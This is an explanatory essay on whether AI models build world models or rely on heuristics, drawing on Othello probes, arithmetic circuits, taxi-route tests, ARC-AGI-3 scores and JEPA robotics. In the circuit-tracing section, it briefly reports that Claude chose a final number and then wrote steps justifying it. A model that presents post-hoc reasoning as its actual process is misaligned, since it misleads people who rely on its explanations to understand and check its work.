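Knowing that a network represents the board doesn't tell us how it calculates the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which it finished working out the board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it apparently used both the board and the shortcuts.

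*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined the calculation in more detail. One rule the group found is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's. This is often right, because a new disc tends to flip its neighbours. It is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and the network then takes longer to reach the correct answer, because later layers have to correct the earlier guess.

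The group found similar rules for choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 local arrangements of discs can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the network's layers detected about three quarters of them with nearly perfect accuracy. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can play in a corner during the first few turns. Switching off one of the pattern-detecting neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5% on average, as expected if many rules overlap. The group concluded that the network probably uses a collection of independent heuristics, but could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

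These heuristics produce the board representation that the earlier teams found, so the network can have both heuristics and a world model. The heuristics also explain why the network still makes an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, while a short conventional program would never make one.

Some readers of the report objected that any algorithm might look like this inside a transformer. A conventional program updates the board one move at a time, up to 60 times. The network has only eight layers, and it can't calculate the current board from the finished board of an earlier move, because both calculations reach each layer at the same time. It therefore has to process many moves at once. One reader compared it with the circuit that adds numbers in a computer chip, whose parts each perform a trivial logical operation. Examined one by one, the parts would look like a mass of unrelated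 local rules, yet together they add correctly every time.

### Arithmetic in language models

An Othello network has room for thousands of rules about a single game, but a general-purpose language model might work differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four such models answer short problems like "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. The models were Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and the older Pythia and GPT-J.

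They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that mattered. They ran the model on one problem and replaced one component's activations with those it had produced on a different problem. If the answer changed a lot, the component was important. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough.

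The researchers could classify 91% of the important neurons by rules that a person could recognise. One neuron responded to subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain range. For 226 − 68, each rule that applies makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

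The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Using Pythia's training checkpoints, the researchers found that the same heuristics had developed gradually, with no sign that a different method had come first.

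Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise answers nor use a general algorithm. This is good evidence that a language model can be right most of the time through heuristics alone, and stronger than the Othello evidence because these models learned from ordinary text. But these models process any number up to a limit (1,000 in the smaller Llama) as a single token, so they have no direct access to the digits used in the method taught in schools. The researchers acknowledge that models that process single digits might work differently. They also tested only what a model does in a single step. A model that writes out a long subtraction column by column is following an algorithm, even if it uses heuristics for each column.

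### Tracing the steps in a deployed model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied related methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company had released in October 2024. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside the model influence each other as it produces a particular answer. These graphs are only hypotheses about how the model reached its answer, so the researchers test them by strengthening or suppressing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

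When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, but a graph of its computation showed an intermediate step for Texas, which the researchers could manipulate. Two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, would be enough to produce this answer, so it doesn't show that the model has a map of the United States. But a system that can chain associations can answer questions that nobody has asked before, which a list of separate pairings cannot do.

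Other examples showed more structure. According to a published review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, when the model was asked for the opposite of a word, the researchers could swap in the features for "synonym", or for a different word or language, and the answer changed to match. The swap to "synonym" needed about the same strength in each language. So the model seems to reuse components for operations like "opposite" across words and languages. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a simple form of planning, in which Claude writes rhyming verse by first choosing the word that will end a line and then writing the line to reach it.

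The same model adds numbers with something close to a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. This resembles what Nikankin and colleagues found in other companies' models, and it suggests that one network can use memorised rules for one task and a more structured process for another.

Circuit tracing also gives a reason not to rely on what models write about their own reasoning. In one mathematics example, Claude settled on a final number and then produced steps that led to it. A written solution that appears to use a world model may therefore be a justification produced after the answer was chosen. But tracing explains only one answer at a time. It can show that Texas plays a part in this answer, but checking whether the model's knowledge of American geography is consistent requires comparing many answers.

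### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first point out that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, for example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full, even though it has no information about the board.

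Their main experiment used Manhattan's street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated turn-by-turn directions between them and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One transformer was trained only on shortest routes. Another was trained on shortest routes calculated after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third was trained on routes that wandered randomly through the streets.

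All three did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible. On trips that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid and reached the destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the actual shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

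The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place. If the destination is also the same, exactly the same continuations are possible after either route. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random wandering passed in 50%. The test is strict, since a network fails if it accepts a single continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.

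They also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their procedure added false streets only when no real ones fit the directions. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map included streets labelled as running northwest that actually ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets around them. To check whether random mistakes could explain these streets, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to Manhattan.

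Finally, the researchers forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a different legal turn, and the network had to continue from the new position. Quanta Magazine describes this as blocking 1% of the streets, but the 1% in the paper is the chance of a forced detour at each turn.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Parameters | Same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
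|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 89 million | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because only about a third of trips would include a detour. That estimate assumes a 1% chance of a detour at each turn and about 40 tokens per trip, the average in the shortest-route training data. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

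The network trained on random wandering (third row) still reached its destination 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced at random. Its training data included many routes that continued after a wrong turn, which efficient trips leave out. This network also had more training data than the others, which may explain some of the difference. But the second network had 14 times as much data as the first and 17 times as many parameters, and it did slightly worse, so more data and parameters alone don't seem to help.

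Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games treated identical boards alike and played almost perfectly after being forced to make different moves, while the one trained on about 140,000 championship games did badly on both tests. These results fit the theorem that agents competent at a wide range of goals must contain a world model, because the networks that learned from more varied situations had more coherent models. The difference between the taxi experiment, which sceptics cite, and the Othello experiment, which optimists cite, may therefore reflect training data more than anything about neural networks in general.

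### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A world model ought to be useful for more than one task. Kepler's laws describe the ellipses that planets follow, but Newton's law of gravitation also explains falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could get from knowledge like Kepler's to knowledge like Newton's.

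Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described only by the positions of its sun and planets at regular intervals. The model became very good at predicting orbits. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

The researchers then trained this network further on a small number of examples of a new task and examined how it filled in the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. A learner that relies on mass, position and velocity should treat two planets alike if those quantities are alike. Across 100 small artificial tasks, the network instead often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets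 in nearly the same state.

They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that averaged the two most similar known cases did well when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for the formula that best fits some data, to find the law behind the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them correct. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

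The five formulas are the most widely repeated result but probably not the strongest. A program that looks for a formula behind bad predictions is likely to find a different one in each sample, so the five formulas don't show that the network had learned five laws of gravity. The choice of Newton's law as the standard is also debatable. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, and the researchers calculated their paths from Kepler's equation, so a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses exactly would have predicted every orbit without any concept of force, and would still have failed this test. The inductive bias probe is harder to dismiss, because Kepler's description also depends on a planet's position and velocity in some form, and the network did not organise its new learning around those quantities.

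The same paper offers an explanation based on Othello. When the researchers trained networks to report the whole board, the reported boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had originally learned. This doesn't contradict the near-perfect probe results from 2022 and 2023. A probe tests whether someone who knows where to look can find the information in the network, while the inductive bias test measures whether the network uses that information when it learns something new from a few examples.

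Even here, the failure was only partial. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Much of what the first network had learned about the board carried over to the new task.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested three large reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with ten values of the force, and had to predict the missing values. The prompt did not explain what the values were. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. A physicist who suspected gravity could have calculated the missing values with a calculator. This suggests that a model can learn a law and still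 fail to recognise when it applies. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and each model had to write out 450 numbers, so some of the errors may have come from the length of the task.

### Do scale, reasoning and tools help?

Larger models do not reliably do better on these tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases, compared with 33% for the smaller GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was better at telling different situations apart, scoring 0.56 against 0.18. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better than the 8-billion-parameter version on both measures, scoring 25% against 18% for consistency and 0.57 against 0.23 for telling situations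 apart. In the arithmetic study, the larger and smaller Llama models both relied on heuristics.

A network's shape may matter more than its size. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports training transformers on the Manhattan routes with 48 layers instead of 12, but with narrower layers to keep the total number of parameters about the same. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them hardly helped. Keeping track of a position is a sequential job, and each layer gives the network one more step to do it. The paper also changed the test trips so that they required planning no further ahead than the training trips, because a network with a sound map might still give incoherent directions if it could not plan the route. This may explain some of the incoherence in the original experiment.

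Other types of network have an advantage over transformers here too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested several on a simple world, a line of five positions where each token means "left", "right" or "stay". An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after every token, scored 0.78 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike, and a transformer scored 0.48. Both predicted legal moves perfectly.

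Reasoning training should help for the same reason that extra layers do. A model that writes out intermediate steps is not limited to a single pass through its network. This is a good reason to expect more coherent answers on long problems, but these experiments provide little direct evidence of it. Only the force test used reasoning models, which mostly failed it, and it didn't compare them with similar models that lacked the training.

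A model that can write and run a route-finding program may give coherent directions even if the network's internal map of Manhattan is incoherent. Testing the network alone would then underestimate what the whole system can do. None of the experiments above measured how much tools improve performance.

These scores are therefore a poor basis for judging the leading models of 2026. Work on coherence still often uses small networks, partly because researchers can control everything such a network learns. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, trains 12-layer transformers on the same Manhattan data. Results from a small network trained on one task can understate or overstate how well large models learn world models. The small network may have enough spare capacity to learn thousands of special rules for its single game,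 whereas a model that must handle all of human writing has to find more general ones. Or its world may be so simple and well covered by the data that it learns a better model of it than any network could learn of an economy.

### A difference of degree

The Othello findings suggest that a network can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. The same network has an internal board that researchers can read and edit, and it calculates that board with hundreds of local rules. Perhaps the two descriptions are ends of a scale, and a large enough set of overlapping heuristics becomes a world model for the cases it covers.

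Addition shows how this could happen. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers and get a total below 1,000. Instead of memorising them all, a system could use 100 rules for the last digit of the total, one for each pair of final digits, and some further rules that narrow the total to ten consecutive numbers. For 226 + 68, the first kind of rule gives a last digit of 4, and the second might place the total between 290 and 299, so the answer must be 294. If the rules cover every case, the system is always right for totals below 1,000, and testing it in that range could not distinguish it from a system that understood addition.

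Above 1,000, the system relying on rules of thumb would still get the last digit right, but it would get the size of the total wrong because it has no rules for it. A system that added column by column would still give correct answers. Testing a network well outside the range of its training is therefore one way to tell whether it has learned a world model or rules of thumb, and the kinds of mistakes it makes are as informative as the number of mistakes. The test is not conclusive, since a world model can also be wrong about unfamiliar conditions.

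A better test is to change a single fact, such as by closing a street in the town with 100 intersections. Researchers could tell a network that a bridge has closed, or edit its activations to the same effect, and then ask many different questions that depend on the bridge, such as the best routes from both sides of the river, the new distance between two shops, and which neighbourhoods an ambulance can no longer reach in ten minutes. A system with a map will give answers that agree with each other, but a system with patches may give a new route that contradicts the new distance. The Othello network passed a test like this when its activations were edited, but only for questions about which moves are legal.

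A third test is whether a short recipe can generate the Othello network's local rules. The reader who compared the network to an adding circuit noted that a short recipe can generate such a circuit for numbers of any length. If a short recipe could generate the network's rules and also give correct rules for a board of 100 squares, it would be reasonable to say that the network had learned the game's algorithm and was running it in parallel. If each rule had to be listed separately, with its own exceptions, a larger world would require many more rules, and "bag of heuristics" would be the better description.

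## Which tasks said to need a world model can AI systems now do?

Researchers can't yet run tests like these on everything a leading model of 2026 knows, so much of the dispute is about what such models can do. Sceptics have named abilities they think a language model will never have. Several benchmarks now measure something close to those abilities, and scores on some rose very quickly in 2026.

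### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

LeCun told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he grants that they handle sequences of symbols well but objects that the physical world does not come as symbols. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so a network can give a probability to every possible next token. The possible next frames of a video can't be listed this way, because each frame contains millions of numbers that vary continuously. Many of these numbers depend on things no one could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so a system that tries to predict them all wastes most of its effort on noise.

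He also thinks language models lack persistent memory and can't plan by imagining the results of actions. Zidan and colleagues argue the same in their survey and add that these models are weak at causal reasoning. Their examples are GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024).

In 2023 LeCun added a mathematical argument. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

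(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes a model can never recover from an error. Models that write out their reasoning often go back and correct mistakes, and their longer answers can be more reliable than short ones.

Marcus is more concerned with stability. He defines a world model as a lasting record of the things in some part of the world, which the system updates as they change. In a 2025 essay he complained that language models fail to build such records even when they have all the information they need. A model can recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. An ordinary chess program never does this, because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with such explicit symbolic structures.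 Yuan Cao, who runs a startup pursuing the same idea, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, which gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes.

### How some early predictions turned out

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. GPT-4 came out 14 months later and easily answered questions like this.

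So LeCun was wrong to predict that a network couldn't learn from text that objects on a table move with it. Perhaps nobody writes that directly, but people do write about knocking a table and spilling the coffee. His broader point could still be right, because answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to clear one.

Marcus published a list of predictions in May 2022 and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on them. He said that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

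- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

These predictions are better than most in this dispute because they have a date and mostly describe something an observer could check. It is too early to score them. The prediction about the cook looks the most likely to prove right, and it is the only one about a task that requires a body.

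### What the three ARC-AGI benchmarks test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first ARC benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Each task shows a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. Memorised answers are little help because each task has its own rule.

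People find these tasks fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmarks, says that two people who attempted the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks without training. Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, 37.6%, of the commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

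Both benchmarks give the solver all the evidence at once. The solver takes no actions and nothing changes over time, so it has to find a rule but doesn't need a full world model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both benchmarks as measures of "passive" intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes much closer to testing whether a system can model something new. It puts the player in a simple turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. In the first section's terms, the player must learn the transition function T(s′ | s, a) by experimenting and then plan with it.

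The scoring rewards players who need few experiments. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, it scores 1%. Thinking is free, since only actions that change the game count. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time.

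Under this formula, a score of 7.8% might mean that a system completed a few levels as efficiently as a good human player, or that it completed all of them but needed about 3.6 times as many actions. People have solved all the games, but the human score doesn't mean that a typical person solves every one. OpenAI estimates from the records of ARC Prize's own tests that the average tester would score 48%.

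The table shows how scores rose in six months on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Astra score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard harness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
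| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also reported that Astra had scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. Both runs used the same games but differed in what the model could remember.

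OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a problem with the standard harness, which OpenAI's researchers noticed when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises earlier material and continues from the summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

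The Provider Adapter does the same for Astra. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as a sign that much of the result is due to the software around the model. That is partly fair, and the article rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. But the adapter preserves what the model has already worked out, and contains no information about the games. Without memory, more reasoning helps because the model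 has to work out so much again on each turn. Lost memory may also explain why no reasoning beats a little in the standard column. A model that doesn't reason in private might put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps, though ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

A harness can also supply reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do itself. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

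The two scores matter for the sceptics' case because persistent memory is one of the things LeCun says language models lack. The 62.7% suggests that he is right about a model that must start afresh on each turn. But in this case, keeping the model's work instead of deleting it remedied the problem without a new kind of network.

### Did Astra build models of the games?

Astra's notes look very much like world models. In one game it recorded the lengths and rotations of several mechanisms, which screen coordinates controlled each one, and the sequence of changes it planned. In another it tracked the turn number, its own position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built a simulator for each game, with a search algorithm to plan moves. For a maze with moving guards, it also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what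 happened.

The earlier work on circuit tracing suggests that a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. That risk is smaller here because Astra's private reasoning disappears after every move on the standard harness, so anything it learns about a game during play can survive only in the notes and the record of moves. A direct test would be to change one line of the notes, such as the position of a control, and see whether Astra's next moves change to match. This would be the written equivalent of editing the board inside the Othello network.

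Astra's efficiency is harder to explain without a world model. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer per level. A system that tried actions roughly at random until something worked would need far more. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, which might have to explore much more even in the games they solved. It now says this was wrong for the leading AI models.

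The best alternative explanation is practice on similar games. Once the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, developers could study it and train their models on many similar games. The Decoder reports some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, from a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle that used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, says training on the genre would produce this pattern, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

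If this explanation is right, the ARC-AGI-3 scores are less impressive but still meaningful. People who have played many puzzle games also guess the rules early, but they still have to work out how those rules apply to a particular level, with its own layout and exceptions. Astra did that almost every time. Its score on games like those in Witness that combine familiar rules in odd ways would be better evidence of how far the ability extends.

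### Is ARC a test of eyesight?

People interpret pictures using visual priors, which are expectations about objects, symmetry, containment and movement that are innate or learned early. Someone who sees a small shape move when they press a key assumes at once that they control it. A language model receives each frame of ARC-AGI-3 as text, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a symbol for each colour. Most people would play badly from a page of 4,096 symbols. On this view, the early scores near zero partly reflected poor perception of the grid, and the later gains might reflect better perception more than better modelling.

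This explanation is probably partly right for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, where much of the work is seeing the shapes, but it explains less about ARC-AGI-3. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled even though the grids stayed the same. If the model had been unable to make out the objects, remembering its earlier thoughts about them would not have helped so much. If text input is a handicap, Astra's results are better evidence of modelling, because it beat most people despite the handicap.

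Prior knowledge may also help the models. The games' human designers tend to use keys, doors, walls and enemies, and a model that has read millions of descriptions of games can guess what these do. It has fewer such hints in a world without human conventions, such as an unfamiliar chemical system.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games are deterministic, have fixed goals and are much simpler than the real world. Determinism matters especially because one observation can establish what an action does. If a door opened on only 30% of pushes, as in the second section's example, a player would need many attempts to learn that.

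### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, with answers that a program can check. Its Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the new model. Epoch corrected a number of the problems between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could not explain such a large rise.

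LeCun can accept this result without changing his view, since mathematics is made of symbols and he already grants that language models handle symbols well. The model also did not have to discover the rules, because mathematics is a closed domain. But the result does refute one version of the argument, that learned associations can solve only easy or familiar problems. The remaining claim must be about domains where the rules are unknown, and there is less evidence about those.

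### Housework, driving and physical judgement

Robots are still poor at housework. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford, AI systems had to control a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks. At the end of 2025, the winning entry had earned about 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The simulation also leaves out many of the difficulties of a real kitchen. Transformer reports that companies are now paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry, because AI systems have so little video of this kind to learn from.

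Machines can learn to drive, but they need far more experience than people do. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, though they sometimes go round in circles for no clear reason. Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles, whereas a person can learn to drive in a few weeks, and Florida requires 50 supervised hours before a teenager can qualify for a licence. Language models have been trained on a great many books about driving but, as Transformer points out, still can't drive.

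Video tests of physical judgement also showed a large gap between people and AI models. For *IntPhys 2*, published in 2025, researchers at Meta made short synthetic videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People could nearly always tell which were possible, but most of the AI models did about as well as guessing. The benchmark predates every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table, and given how fast those scores rose, its results may be a poor guide to what current models can do.

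These failures may have causes other than a missing world model. Cooking also takes sensitive hands, fast reactions and enough practice with wet, soft and slippery things. A robot could correctly predict what will happen to an egg and still break it because its gripper can't feel the shell. To attribute a failure to the world model, researchers would need to show that the robot's predictions were wrong, but most benchmarks record only whether it finished the task.

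### Systems built to have world models

If the lack of a world model were the main obstacle, systems designed around one should do better at these tasks. A few results are available to check this.

LeCun's preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token itself, and many video generators predict every pixel. A JEPA predicts a summary. One network, the encoder E, turns the video so far (x) and what comes next (y) into two short lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, tries to get from the first list to the second, given any action a that the system took. Training reduces the error

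‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖.

The encoder determines what goes into the summary, so it can leave out the movement of the leaves and keep the position of the car. But it could also reduce the error to zero without learning anything, by turning every video into a row of zeros. Designers commonly prevent this by comparing the predictions with the output of a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

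Meta released V-JEPA 2, the best-known system of this kind, in June 2025. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting summaries of hidden parts of each clip. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to train a predictor that takes actions into account. For each task, the robot receives a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements and selects the one whose predicted summary is closest to that of the picture. The robot makes the first movement, and the system plans again. Meta reports that the robot picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts in laboratories new to the system.

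This is planning with a learned world model in the full sense, and 62 hours is very little robot data. But the tasks were very simple. For tasks with several stages, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position.

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, have managed longer tasks, though only in simulation. Like the Atari system in the first section, Dreamer practises inside a model it has learned. DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without learning from human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings and did not play the game until the researchers tested it. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. It made a stone pickaxe, an earlier step, in more than 90% of attempts.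 Part of the reason for the drop is probably that small errors in an imagined world add up over a long task.

DeepMind had shown earlier with MuZero that a learned model can support superhuman play. Zidan and colleagues write that MuZero was not given the rules of its games and learned to predict only the quantities it needed for planning.

Google's Genie 3 generates scenes from text in which an AI agent can walk and jump but can't perform more complex actions. Transformer quotes World Labs, which makes a similar system, as saying that such programs show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. As in the taxi experiment, the individual outputs are plausible but aren't based on a consistent map.

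LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta in late 2025, to build world models that predict the effects of actions in general, including abstract ones such as entering a new market. The company has raised over $1 billion and, according to Transformer, has no plans to earn revenue yet. The article mentions no results from the company. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly "GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them where language models were in 2019.

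Systems with an explicit world model are behind language models on most tasks that both can attempt, and ahead on a few involving robots. They have also had far less money and data, so LeCun can reasonably say the comparison is premature. Success for AMI Labs would show that he was right about what a network should predict. It would not vindicate critics who think learned associations can't produce a world model, because systems like V-JEPA 2 also learn by gradual adjustment.

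### What a score can show

When a system solves a task that was supposed to need a world model, either the task did not need one or the system has one. We can't tell which from the score alone. Oh (2026) distinguishes two kinds of world model in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. An explicit model is a separate component that the system can run forward to simulate the future, as in Dreamer. An implicit model is predictive knowledge spread through a network, with no part that could be removed and run separately. Two systems could get the same score using different kinds of model.

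High scores are still evidence of a world model, and the evidence is stronger when a system without one would be less likely to achieve them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system that builds models beats the median person on 90% of new games, while one that relies on rules of thumb from its training does so on 50% of games in a familiar genre and 5% in an unfamiliar one. A win is then 1.8 times as likely with model-building in the familiar genre and 18 times as likely in the unfamiliar one, so the choice of test matters. A hundred wins in the same genre add less evidence than they seem to, because the same training could explain all of them.

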